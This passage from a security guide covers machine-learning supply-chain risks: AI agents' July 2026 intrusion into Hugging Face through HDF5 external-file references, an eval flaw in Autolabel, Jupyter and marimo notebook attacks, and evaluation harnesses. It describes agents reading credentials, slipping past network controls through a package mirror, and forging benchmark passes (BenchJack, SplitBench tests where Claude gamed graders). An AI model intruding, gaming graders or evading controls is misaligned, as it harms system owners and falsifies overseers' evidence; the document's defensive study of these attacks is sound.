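Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, which ran from 9 to 13 July. Most attempts failed. The count includes two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. noze's daily figures put 12,699 of the actions on 11 to 13 July, and some of those also took place outside those systems.

Hugging Face identified only five datasets in which the agents had accessed customer content. The company first wrote that these held solutions to the cybersecurity tests, according to text quoted by skybrian (2026) in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It later said only that their names and files suggested a connection. The agents also read records of search queries and an internal database. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against judging the whole intrusion by the five datasets,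 since the agents also read one secret object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had written to the database or copied it in bulk. Its public models, datasets and hosted apps showed no tampering, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. But the agents downloaded four private code repositories, by OpenAI's count. They also changed one private repository and opened a draft proposal that started an automated build. Someone closed the proposal before its changes reached a release. noze writes that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with the change to the private repository. Dubach's narrower statement that no unauthorised change shipped is consistent with both accounts.

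The damage was modest partly because of what the agents were looking for. They had administrator rights and write access to source code, and a different intruder might have done more harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the paths that the agents used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. Its monitoring had produced warnings during the attack, but none with a high enough priority, so the company changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes. The HDF5 fix was a change in Hugging Face's own dataset software, according to Heber (2026), who directs the HDF Group, which maintains the format. Updating the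 HDF5 library did not give that fix to other services that open HDF5 files.

### Was it a flaw in HDF5?

The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* points out that external storage is a documented feature and has been part of HDF5 since version 1.0.0 in 1998. The uploaded files were valid, and the library read the files they named, as intended, with the permissions of the service that called it. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. On this view, the vulnerable part was the service, which accepted files from strangers, could read its own secrets and sent the result back.

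The HDF Group is right about the file read, and a team that responded by updating its HDF5 library would have stayed exposed to it. But the group goes too far in suggesting that memory errors played no part in the incident. OpenAI's report describes a separate HDF5 technique from the same day, which made a worker return some of the memory next to the data it should have read. The report doesn't say whether the error was in the HDF5 library or in other software on the worker.

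Although the behavior is documented, Heber of the HDF Group writes that the incident revealed a gap between what HDF5 can do and what modern services assume about an uploaded file. He wants a mode for untrusted files in which the library denies outside references by default. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks developers which features such a mode should permit. The default matters because few developers of preview services will have read about a storage option from 1998. Scientific projects that need this option, for example to describe an existing file of measurements without copying it, could switch it on for their own data.

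Other HDF5 features should be restricted along with external storage. A file can contain links to objects in other HDF5 files. It can also contain virtual datasets, which assemble an array from several source files. The HDF5 library can also load compression plugins, which are compiled programs on the reader's machine. Setting the environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::` turns these plugins off.

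A program can look for the other features before it reads any values:

```python
import h5py

def check(group):
    for name in group:
        link = group.get(name, getlink=True)
        if not isinstance(link, h5py.HardLink):
            raise ValueError(f"{name} is a link")
        item = group[name]
        if isinstance(item, h5py.Group):
            check(item)
        elif isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset):
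            if item.external or item.is_virtual:
                raise ValueError(f"{name} uses another file")

with h5py.File("demo.h5", "r") as f:
    check(f)
```

For `demo.h5` this raises an error without opening `notes.txt`. The function also refuses links within the same file, because such a link can point to another that leads outside it. Some legitimate files will fail the check, but their creators can usually save a copy without links. The check still uses the HDF5 parser, so it doesn't protect against memory errors in that parser.

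### Autolabel and a CSV cell

Even a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values, can cause code to run if the program that reads it is badly written. HiddenLayer's *Eval on CSV data allows arbitrary code execution in the ClassificationTaskValidate class* (2024) describes such a flaw in Autolabel, a library that uses language models to label data. When Autolabel validated a classification dataset, it compared each label with a list of permitted ones. A label could also be a list, so the library passed any text in square brackets to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

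This file would have printed a word:

```
example,label
Great film,[print("hello")]
```

Python has to call `print` to evaluate the list. The call returns `None`, which isn't a permitted label, so Autolabel shows the user an error, but only after the code has run. HiddenLayer rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and listed versions 0.0.8 and newer as affected. A second flaw of the same kind affected tasks in which one text can have several labels.

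The developers needed only to read a list, for which Python has a safer function:

```python
from ast import literal_eval
labels = literal_eval(value)
```

`literal_eval` accepts numbers, text and lists but doesn't call functions, so it rejects the cell above. The Autolabel flaw is small and old, but the same mistake is easy to make wherever a table holds something more complicated than a number or a word.

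### Choosing a format and a reader

Parquet, JSON Lines (one JSON record per line) or CSV will usually do for text and numbers. These formats store values and generally don't need scripts or outside files. The program that reads them should still never evaluate a cell as code, and if it uses PyArrow, it needs a version that fixes the 2023 flaw. A column may also contain file paths, such as the location of each row's image, which act as references to other files when a program opens them. A loader can resolve each path to its full form and refuse any that leads outside the dataset's folder.

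Some data only exists in a richer format. A team can convert it once and give everyone else the plain copy, but it has to reject references to outside files before converting. Otherwise the converter reads those files and writes their contents into the new dataset as ordinary values. The Parquet copy of a hostile HDF5 file could then contain the converter's access keys, and publishing it would give them to the attacker. The same can happen to a researcher who cleans up somebody else's dataset on a laptop and uploads the result.

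The process that parses the data should run under an account that can read the upload, write the result and do little else. Starting it with no environment variables helps, but if the parent process keeps keys in its own environment and runs under the same account, the parsing process can normally read them through `/proc` on Linux. A separate account, or a container without access to the parent process, prevents this. Template evaluation should be off for every field in a dataset's configuration, and the program should reject any position or length that isn't a whole number before other code uses it.

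### How a failure shows

The clearest sign is text in a preview that nobody put in the dataset. It may look like a list of settings, part of the service's own source code or a system file. With the HDF5 technique, it can also appear as a column of numbers from 0 to 255, because the file can declare the values as bytes. Someone glancing at the preview may mistake these numbers for image data. If the preview shows 49 in place of `{{ 7 * 7 }}`, something evaluated the field. Hatagale recommends testing a service with this expression and with an HDF5 reference to a system file, which the service should reject.

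A team can make the second test safer by putting a file containing a made-up word on its own worker and uploading a version of `demo.h5` that names this file. The word should not appear afterwards in the preview, logs, caches, converted copies or anywhere else. If the service reports that the file doesn't exist, it tried to follow the path and would probably have succeeded with a correct one. A different error for missing files also lets an attacker find out which files a worker has.

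## Notebooks and notebook servers

Researchers often take their first look at a downloaded dataset in a notebook, a document that combines text, code and results. They also send each other notebooks to show how they got a result. The notebook appears in a web browser, but a program called the notebook server runs the code, often on a machine that holds the team's data and keys.

### What a notebook file can do

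The most common notebook software comes from Jupyter, an open-source project. Jupyter describes its notebook files as simple JSON documents, divided into cells. This is a code cell together with the output from the last time someone ran it:

```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 1,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": ["print(\"hello\")"],
  "outputs": [
    {"output_type": "stream", "name": "stdout", "text": ["hello\n"]}
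  ]
}
```

The code under `source` runs when the user runs the cell, with all the permissions of the user's account. A line that starts with an exclamation mark, such as `!echo hello`, runs as a shell command instead of Python. A line such as `%pip install` adds or replaces packages, and installing a package can run code from it, as with a model's dependencies. Every other program that uses the same environment gets the new package too.

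Jupyter's format stores plain text in one kind of saved output and richer content, such as images, HTML or JavaScript, in another. The notebook page can send code to the server, so if a script in a saved output ran as soon as the page opened, it could run commands on the server before the user had clicked on anything.

Outputs can also mislead, because the file doesn't tie an output to the code above it. Anyone with a text editor can put a convincing chart under code that does something else. The metadata mostly holds settings, such as which language to use, but it can make JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, hide a cell's code, so someone scrolling through the notebook sees the results and may never notice the code.

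### What Jupyter's signature covers

Jupyter's trust model is meant to prevent code from running just because a user has opened someone else's notebook. According to Jupyter, the server computes a signature when a user runs and saves a notebook. The server stores this signature, a digest of the notebook's contents and a secret key, in a database that only that user can write to. When the user opens a notebook, the server recomputes the signature and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, the saved HTML and JavaScript work normally. Otherwise, Jupyter removes active content from the HTML and doesn't run the JavaScript.

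Suppose Ana saves a notebook with an interactive chart and sends it to Ben. Ben's key is different from Ana's, so his server finds no match and the chart doesn't work. Ben can run the notebook himself or choose "Trust Notebook", which computes a signature with his key and stores it. Jupyter does not inspect the code at any point.

| What Ben does | Saved HTML and JavaScript | Code cells |
|---|---|---|
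| Opens Ana's notebook | Jupyter blocks anything active | Do not run |
| Chooses "Trust Notebook" | Works, now and when he reopens the file | Do not run |
| Runs all cells | New outputs replace the old ones, and Jupyter trusts them | Run with Ben's permissions |

The signature covers the whole file, including the code. IPython, the project from which Jupyter grew, described it as a hash of the notebook's entire contents. If someone changes one character of code after Ben has signed the notebook, the signature no longer matches and Jupyter blocks the old outputs. But Ben can still run the changed code, because the signature only affects how Jupyter handles saved outputs when it opens the notebook. Jupyter's documentation states that code a user chooses to run "should be allowed to do anything".

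The word "trusted" can therefore be misleading. According to a comment in an old copy of the source code on RhodeCode, a cell with no output, or with only simple printed text, always counts as trusted. Jupyter's current documentation also says that saving a notebook after clearing its untrusted outputs makes it trusted. A user could download a notebook full of hostile code, clear the outputs, save it and have a trusted notebook whose code nobody has read.

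Teams can share one signature database to avoid repeated warnings, but then one person's decision to trust a notebook applies to everyone who uses the database. The filter for untrusted content can also fail. In 2021 Jupyter's developers fixed flaws that let an untrusted notebook run code when opened, so the software needs regular updates even if users are careful.

### What access to a notebook gave IBM's testers

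Notebooks have access to many systems because it is convenient to use them all from one place. To train a model, a researcher may need the company's data, a cloud role that can start GPU machines, a token for the model registry and a shared folder for results. The quickest way to connect a notebook to all of these is often to paste the credentials into a cell or set them as environment variables.

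Hawkins describes a scenario in which his team at IBM X-Force Red took a data scientist's credentials for Azure ML, Microsoft's machine-learning platform, from the person's workstation. The credentials let the testers open a notebook that contained a plain-text password for MLflow, a program that tracks experiments and stores models. With that password, they could list and download the models in the company's registry. The password was there so that the notebook could send training results to MLflow.

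Amazon's SageMaker lets administrators attach a start-up script to the machine that runs a notebook, usually to install packages. Using keys with full access to SageMaker, the testers stopped a notebook machine, attached their own script and restarted the machine, without editing a notebook. The script ran as root, the account with complete control of the machine. Anyone who can change a notebook's start-up script can run code on its machine, so they belong in the inventory's list of people who can write to the notebook. In slides from 2025, Hawkins credits Or Azarzar with describing the technique earlier, in 2021.

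Like the testers' attacks on model registries, these scenarios start with stolen credentials, and they are carried out by human intruders rather than by hostile notebook files. Code in a hostile file could still read the same password in the Azure ML notebook if it ran under the same account and had access to the folder.

### A server that anyone can reach

A hostile notebook needs a user to run it, and a login page doesn't stop a logged-in user from doing so. If a notebook server is exposed, an attacker can connect over the network and supply their own code, even when every notebook on the server is harmless. Reading notebooks carefully therefore doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

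By default, Jupyter requires a token, a long random string that it prints in the terminal as part of a web address. Anyone who gets that address, perhaps from a log or a screenshot, can log in. Users can also turn off authentication by setting both the token and the password to empty strings, but the Jupyter project advises against this unless something else controls access. Once logged in, every user can do everything unless an administrator has set up finer permissions.

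The two threats can combine on a shared server. JupyterHub gives each member of a group their own notebook server behind one address, and JavaScript from one user's notebook might attack another user's server. Browsers limit what a page can do to a different domain, and JupyterHub's *Security Overview* calls separate subdomains the only reliable way to isolate users' servers.

### Marimo: nine hours and 41 minutes

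Marimo is a newer notebook program that stores notebooks as ordinary Python files. It includes a terminal for typing commands to the machine. In April 2026 its developers disclosed that the terminal accepted connections without checking who was connecting, although other parts of Marimo did check. The flaw, CVE-2026-39987, let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it with Marimo's permissions.

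Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the advisory appeared on 8 April at 21:50 UTC and that the security company saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later, at 07:31 UTC the next morning (09:31 in Paris). A team in Paris that started work at nine would have had about half an hour to read the advisory and update. Nobody had published a working attack, but the advisory identified the part of the program that lacked the check.

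Sysdig saw the attack on decoy servers that it set up after the disclosure. Others may have been attacked sooner, so the real gap between disclosure and first attack could be shorter. The intruder spent nine seconds confirming that commands worked, then came back to look around. By 07:44 the intruder had read a file of fake cloud keys, in a session that lasted less than three minutes. In the first twelve hours, 125 other addresses probed the decoys, but none used the flaw.

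More attackers followed. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counts 662 events (individual actions, not victims) on Sysdig's decoys between 11 and 14 April, from about a dozen sources. One attacker tried more than 15 ways to make the server connect back to them. When these all failed, the attacker took a database address and password from the environment variables and logged in to the database. Blocking outgoing internet connections did not prevent this, because the database was on the internal network.

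Another attacker fetched a back door from a Hugging Face Space, a page meant for hosting small apps. The Space contained no model, so a model scanner would have had nothing to inspect. After the ARTEX campaign, ThreatRoundup suggested allowing downloads from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. That rule would have let the back door through.

Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May that began with an exposed marimo notebook. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the notebook and used them to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's store for secrets. The attacker then used the key to enter a gateway machine, and from there copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in the post add up to about 69 minutes. The post does not make clear whether the systems were decoys. Clark concludes that a language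 model chose the later commands, partly because a planning note in Chinese appeared among them. The attack depended on the notebook's credentials being able to read the SSH key, whether or not a model chose the commands.

#### Which versions need the update

Sysdig listed marimo versions up to 0.20.4 as vulnerable, while marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* lists versions up to 0.22.5. GitLab's advisory database lists every version before 0.23.0, the version with the fix. A team that relied on Sysdig's range might have left version 0.21 running, so 0.23.0 is the version to check for.

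Official lists were also slower than the attackers. When Sysdig published its first report on 9 April, the flaw did not yet have a CVE number. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, two weeks after the first known attack. Teams that run notebook servers should follow the projects' own advisories and keep the servers off the public internet, so that a late update does less harm. A server that listens only on its own machine can still be used remotely through an SSH tunnel, which is encrypted and requires a login.

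### Choosing how to run a notebook

A stranger's notebook is best read outside the notebook program. This script prints all its code, including cells that the metadata hides, without running any of it:

```python
import nbformat

nb = nbformat.read("shared.ipynb", as_version=4)
for number, cell in enumerate(nb.cells):
    if cell.cell_type == "code":
        print(f"--- cell {number} ---")
        print(cell.source)
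```

Lines in a notebook that install packages, start shell commands, download files or decode long strings of text deserve the most attention. Any file the notebook imports from the same folder also needs to be read. If the notebook loads a model or dataset, it also carries the risks of that model or dataset.

The next step is to clear the saved outputs:

```
jupyter nbconvert --clear-output --inplace shared.ipynb
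```

Clearing a notebook's outputs removes any active content in them. It also helps to clear them before sharing the notebook, since they may contain customer records or keys that somebody printed while debugging. Clearing doesn't remove keys written in cells or older copies in version control, so a key left in either place has to be replaced.

The notebook can then run in a fresh container or virtual machine that has no standing credentials and no access to the user's home folder. If it needs real data, the team can give it read access to only that dataset, preferably with a short-lived credential. Restarting the notebook's Python process is not enough, because installed packages and changed files remain. Hawkins also recommends a virtual environment, but Python's built-in kind only keeps packages separate, so code inside it can still read the user's files and use the user's keys. He also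 suggests limiting how long notebook code may run, which could interrupt a long session but would hardly have stopped the three-minute theft that Sysdig recorded.

Notebooks that run regularly should become scripts. Suppose an analyst at the company with the nightly benchmark job uses a notebook every Monday to chart the scores. `jupyter nbconvert --to script` extracts the code into an ordinary Python file, which a colleague can review without scrolling past saved charts. The script always runs from top to bottom, whereas people can run notebook cells in any order and may get a result that depends on a cell they have since deleted. The script can also run under an account that can only read the scores and write the chart, instead of the analyst's own. Exploratory work is still easier in a notebook, and a notebook that will run only once isn't worth converting.

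### How a failure shows

A hostile notebook may show no sign of an attack in its output, since its author controls what the cells print. Comparing the installed packages before and after a run, for example with `pip freeze`, can reveal a package that doesn't appear in the visible code. New scheduled tasks, or programs that keep running after the notebook has closed, are stronger signs of an attack. Finding none of these proves little, because code that only copies a key doesn't need to change anything on the machine.

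One way to test a server is to open its address from another machine in a private browser window, where it should refuse the connection or ask for a login. This catches a server with authentication turned off, but it would have missed the marimo flaw, because only the terminal lacked an authentication check. The clue there would have been terminal connections from unfamiliar addresses in the server's logs. On SageMaker, Hawkins advises looking for one account that lists the notebook machines, creates a start-up configuration, then stops, updates and restarts a machine within 24 hours.

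Cloud logs may show the theft of a key when the notebook server's own logs don't. A notebook's key should normally be used only from that notebook's machine, so use from anywhere else deserves an alert. Counting requests per address is less reliable. In the May intrusion, the attacker spread 12 requests over 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so no single address looked busy. Sysdig's first intruder went straight for a file of cloud keys, so a team can also leave a fake one, with no permissions, on the notebook server and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

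## Evaluation harnesses

A single run of an evaluation harness opens most of the artifacts described so far. On coding benchmarks, the harness also runs programs that the model has just written.

### Four places where outside code enters

lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, is widely used to test language models. The user names a model and one or more tasks on the command line. A task is usually a YAML file, a plain-text list of settings, such as this one for film reviews:

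```yaml
task: film_reviews
dataset_path: your-org/reviews
test_split: test
doc_to_text: "{{text}} Good or bad?"
doc_to_target: label
process_docs: !function utils.prepare
metric_list:
  - metric: !function utils.my_metric
    aggregation: mean
```

The two `!function` entries name Python functions in `utils.py`, a file in the same folder. Like a model's custom code, `utils.py` runs as soon as the harness imports it, before the model sees any questions. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, a task can use such functions to prepare the data, produce the question, expected answer and answer choices, and compute the metric. *TaskConfig* also allows functions that load the dataset, filter the model's answers and process the results. A task can also be a complete Python class. An `include` line takes settings from another file, possibly in a different folder, so a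 reviewer has to read that file too.

The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* shows the order of a run. The harness creates the model, loads the tasks, then puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. Outside code can enter at four points:

| What enters | When its code can run | Setting that controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | When the harness creates the model | `--trust_remote_code`, for custom code only |
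| Task definition and metric functions | When the harness loads the task, and during scoring | None |
| Benchmark data | When the dataset library reads it | Depends on the library and its version |
| Programs that the model writes | During scoring | `unsafe_code` in the task file and `--confirm_run_unsafe_code` |

The settings in the last row can't be relied on to stop a hostile task from running code. A task's author sets `unsafe_code: true` if the task runs generated programs, and lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* lists `--confirm_run_unsafe_code` as the user's consent. But the harness passes on this consent only after it has created the model and loaded the tasks, so withholding it doesn't stop the code in `utils.py`. Setting `unsafe_code` is also voluntary, so a hostile author can leave it at its default of false and put the code in a metric function.

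The command `lm-eval validate` isn't a safe way to inspect a stranger's task either. It checks the metric functions and fills in the templates with sample data, so it probably runs some of the code the user wanted to check. The Python files and templates are best read in a text editor. In Lighteval, another harness, a custom task is a Python file, as Hugging Face's *Adding a Custom Task* explains, so it is hard to mistake for data.

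The benchmark data may come from yet another publisher, since the task file only names the dataset. Its rows fill the gaps in the task's templates. Jinja doesn't evaluate text it inserts, so a film review containing `{{ 7 * 7 }}` stays unchanged. Jinja does evaluate the surrounding template, so whether the harness uses Jinja's sandbox matters as much here as it does for chat templates.

### Running what the model wrote

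A harness can score a multiple-choice question by comparing two letters. To score a program, it usually has to run it, because two correct programs can look completely different. HumanEval, a well-known benchmark from 2021, has 164 small Python problems with tests. The `code_eval` metric from Hugging Face joins the model's program and the test into one text and runs the result. A joined text might look like this:

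```python
print("hello")
def add(a, b):
    return a + b

assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

Python executes the first line of the model's program before it reaches the test, and would execute anything else the model had put there. The metric can also estimate the chance that at least one of 100 attempts solves a problem. That estimate requires at least 100 programs per problem, or 16,400 for all of HumanEval, far more than anyone will read before running them.

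According to the warning in `code_eval`, a model is "highly unlikely" to do something overtly malicious, and destructive mistakes are the greater concern. That was reasonable for the models of 2021, but it's a poor assumption for a job that tests strangers' models. Whoever trains a model can teach it to write a particular program when it sees a well-known benchmark question. Safetensors weights and `trust_remote_code=False` don't prevent this because the code arrives as the model's answer, so the nightly benchmark job could refuse custom code from every publisher and still run a publisher's code.

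Harnesses differ in how they get the user's consent to run programs. OpenAI published HumanEval with the line that runs the programs commented out, so that users would read the warning before enabling it. Hugging Face's metric won't run unless the environment variable `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL` is set to 1. EvalScope, a newer harness, runs HumanEval programs in the local environment by default and recommends a sandbox. Anyone who sets `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL=1` in a container image also consents for everyone who later uses that image. Consent doesn't limit what a program can do, and the default time limit in Hugging Face's metric and EvalScope, three or four seconds per problem, stops endless loops but leaves enough time to copy a key.

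Services that run other people's code are also useful to attackers. In July 2026, attackers took over a public code-evaluation service and used it as a staging base.

### The study of 57 harnesses

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, examined 57 public harnesses, each with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. They read the documentation, ran some components themselves and divided the work of a harness into five stages:

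1. **Provisioning**: installing the harness and setting up credentials.
2. **Specification**: preparing the model, the test data and the reference answers or judges.
3. **Execution**: running the model on the test data.
4. **Assessment**: scoring each answer and combining the scores.
5. **Reporting**: presenting the results.

Zhao and colleagues then collected 19,638 GitHub issues (bug reports, requests and questions from users) up to January 2026. Of these, 16,560 concerned evaluation. They tuned a language model to agree with their own labels on a sample of 377 issues, then used it to sort all 16,560 by stage and cause. The specification stage, where a harness integrates outside models, datasets and scoring judges, accounted for 41.4%, or about 6,900 issues.

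The study measures operational problems, not attacks. Missing features and poor documentation caused 59.9% of the issues in Specification, so the 41.4% mostly reflects how much trouble people have connecting things. It is also consistent with how a run works, since the model, the task and the data all enter in that stage. But the programs a model writes appear in Execution and usually run in Assessment, so a team that used the 41.4% to decide where to look for attacks could miss those programs.

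Missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal state are more relevant to security. They caused 17.2% of all issues and were common in every stage. A missing check usually leads to a crash or a wrong number, but a hostile file may also exploit it. Zhao and colleagues counted the issues without rating their severity, so the share that an attacker could use is unknown.

### Why a small harness can do a lot of damage

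The study leaves out the harnesses that teams write for themselves, often because a benchmark is private or needs an unusual metric. The core of such a harness can be very short:

```python
def score(answer, test):
    scope = {}
    exec(answer, scope)   # runs the model's program
    exec(test, scope)     # runs the test in the same process
    return 1
```

The function works the first time, so its author moves on to the results. A colleague who reviews it will find nothing malicious, because the dangerous text doesn't exist until a model writes it. A script meant for one afternoon can then end up in a nightly job.

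The script also needs a lot of access. It runs on an expensive GPU machine, often with a key for each commercial model that it tests or uses as a judge. It has a hub token for private models and write access to the place where the team keeps its scores. Public harnesses need similar access. Of the 57 in the study, 75.4% require a login for model or dataset repositories, and 68.4% require keys for model services. Only 12 offer a ready-made container image, so most users have to build any isolation themselves.

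Nobody seems to have counted how many in-house harnesses run generated code on a machine that holds their credentials. The argument that these harnesses are riskier than their size suggests is based on how people usually write and use them, so it doesn't apply to a short script that compares answer letters on a machine with no credentials.

### Damage to the host and falsified scores

A hostile program can harm the machine that runs it, for example by copying keys, deleting files or installing a miner. It can also make the harness record a pass for an unsolved task. Either can happen without the other. A false score matters because people use scores to decide which model to buy or deploy.

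*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) traces most falsified scores to one design decision, letting the grader trust results from an environment that the graded program controls. That program can change the tests, read the expected answers or forge the report. The paper cites BenchJack, an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents without solving the tasks.

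The two harms call for different measures:

| Measure | Damage to the host | Falsified score |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network or credentials | Prevents most of it | Little effect if the grader is in the same sandbox |
| Limits on time, memory and disk | Keep one program from exhausting the machine | Little effect |
| Expected answers and verdict outside the sandbox | No effect | Prevents forged reports |
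| Fresh environment for each test | Removes anything left behind in the sandbox | Stops one test from influencing another |
| Size limit and strict format for results | Protects the grader's machine | Keeps malformed results from counting as a pass |
| Separate account for publishing scores | Keeps the write token away from the program | Protects scores already stored |

A stronger sandbox doesn't prevent falsified scores, because the program uses access that the benchmark gives it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the same attacks would work inside a separate virtual machine. Moving the tests to a clean container isn't enough if that container still produces the verdict. They report an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the tests this way for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and also hardened them repeatedly. The strongest attacker still succeeded in 63%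 of its attempts.

### How SplitBench separates the grader

SplitBench (Houlamy et al., November 2026) applies privilege separation, an old security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. The evaluated program returns a bounded result, and the grader runs in a location the program can't write to.

One of their examples is a task to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". Grading takes these steps:

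1. The agent edits the language's source code in its own environment, which contains no hidden answers.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed, but only from permitted folders and without the test files.
3. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network.
4. The grader, called the Oracle, sends the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` to this environment and keeps the expected value to itself.
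5. A small program called an adapter runs the expression and returns the value.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply is a single JSON value of limited size with the right fields.
7. The Oracle compares the value with "ace" and decides.

The agent's code may take over the whole environment in steps 3 to 5, including the adapter. It can't pass by reporting that the test passed, because the Oracle only compares values. It has to return "ace", and for a well-tested task the easiest way to do that is to solve the task. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets a new environment, so one test can't leave anything behind for the next.

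Programming contests have a similar problem, since their graders compile and run programs from people who want to win. Houlamy and colleagues cite Mareš's 2021 survey *Security of Grading Systems*, which recommends keeping trusted grading components apart from submissions, running submissions in a sandbox and connecting the two through a narrow interface. SplitBench does the same and mainly adds step 2, because an agent leaves behind a whole modified environment, whereas a contestant submits one program.

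The grader still has to read a hostile program's output, so it can be attacked too. Contest graders must handle submissions that fill the disk. In one SplitBench task, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number from the program, and a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Houlamy and colleagues found the flaw in a review and put a memory limit on every Oracle.

#### The experiment and its cost

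Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. They converted 180 tasks. Most of the other 22 either needed something that a set of files can't capture, such as a running service, or set a speed target.

Two other models then attempted the tasks, and the original graders and SplitBench scored the same files. Their scores matched in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 5 of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores.

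Claude Opus 5.5 also played the attacker, with instructions to get a pass without solving the task. It made 360 attempts, half of them with full knowledge of the grading code but not of the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 attempts. The others ended as follows:

| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
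| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the passes exploited tests that were too loose. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. Securing the grader wouldn't fix such a test. In the three faked implementations, the program returned what the Oracle expected without implementing the feature the task required. One of the two conversion errors was a comment in the Oracle's code that revealed the answer. A person reading the file would probably have noticed it.

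The zero in the last row is encouraging, but the attacker was told not to try to escape the container or attack the network controls, so the experiment tests protection of the score and gives little evidence about protection of the host. The same model also converted, reviewed and attacked the tasks, and may have missed the same weakness each time. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still accepts the test program's own report for tests of existing features, because there can be thousands of these tests. An agent could forge those reports, though not the results for the new feature.

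In a separate check, the converting agents wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. Only the first result is a finding, because a conversion had to reject these attacks to be admitted.

The conversions took a median of just under two hours and about $10 per task at public prices, or roughly $3,000 in total. This excludes later corrections and the agents that coordinated the work. The median time the tested models needed barely changed, rising from 152 to 157 seconds for one and from 279 to 280 for the other. For a company that chooses models by their scores, $3,000 is cheap. A small team with one private benchmark will mostly need working hours rather than money.

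### Choices for a team that writes its own harness

The simplest option is to avoid running generated code. If a question has a short answer, such as a number or a letter, the harness can prompt the model for that answer and compare it with the correct one. The harness can then be a small script, though the model and dataset still need the precautions from earlier sections.

If the model has to write programs, the work divides naturally into four processes. One calls the model and saves its answers as text. A second runs each program in a fresh sandbox that contains no keys, expected answers or results from earlier runs. The grader reads the output and compares it with the expected answers. A publisher holds the only token that can change the results, and accepts nothing but scores. For a test with a single number or text as its answer, the grader can be this short:

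```python
import json

def grade(stream, expected):
    raw = stream.read(10_001)
    if len(raw) > 10_000:
        return False
    try:
        answer = json.loads(raw)
    except (ValueError, RecursionError):
        return False
    return type(answer) is type(expected) and answer == expected
```

The function stops reading after 10,001 characters, so a program that prints forever can't fill the grader's memory. A program that prints nothing and never ends would keep the function waiting, so the sandbox also needs a time limit. The function counts anything unreadable as a failure. If the grader loaded the result with pickle, the program could run code in the grader despite the sandbox.

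An agent needs access to a model while it works on a task. In SplitBench, a relay outside the environment forwards the agent's requests and adds the credentials, so the agent is never given a key. The agent can reach only the sites that the task needs, but this restriction can fail. In OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents got past the network controls through a package mirror they were allowed to use.

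Custom metrics are best kept in the team's own code, with a fixed table of the names that task files may use. If outsiders have to supply their own scoring functions, those functions need a sandbox too. Scale AI runs its customers' functions in a sandbox on its own servers and restricts what the functions can import.

Teams that use Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, have an easier option. In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a component that runs submitted code inside the grader's container as a user with few permissions. Houlamy and colleagues note that the expected answers stay in that container, protected only by file permissions. This protection is weaker than SplitBench's but much better than running the program and its test in one process, as the `score` function does.

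### Signs that separation has failed

A few harmless submissions will show most failures. The team can feed them to the harness in place of a model's answers:

- A program that does nothing, one that prints the word "passed" and one that stops with an error should all fail.
- A program that lists the names of its environment variables should find none of the team's keys.
- A program that searches its files for a made-up word, which the team has added to the expected answers, should not find it.
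- A program that writes `hello.txt` during one test should not find the file during the next.

These checks are worth repeating after every change to the harness, because a new feature can easily put a key or an answer file back in the sandbox. The known correct solution should still pass, since a grader that rejects everything would also satisfy the first check.

In normal operation, it is a clear warning if any account other than the publisher's changes stored scores. A sudden near-perfect score is harder to interpret, because ordinary bugs can cause one too. Zhao and colleagues describe an error in lm-evaluation-harness that gave a model almost perfect scores for summarising texts. The error didn't cause a crash, and nobody noticed it until a user compared the scores with published ones.

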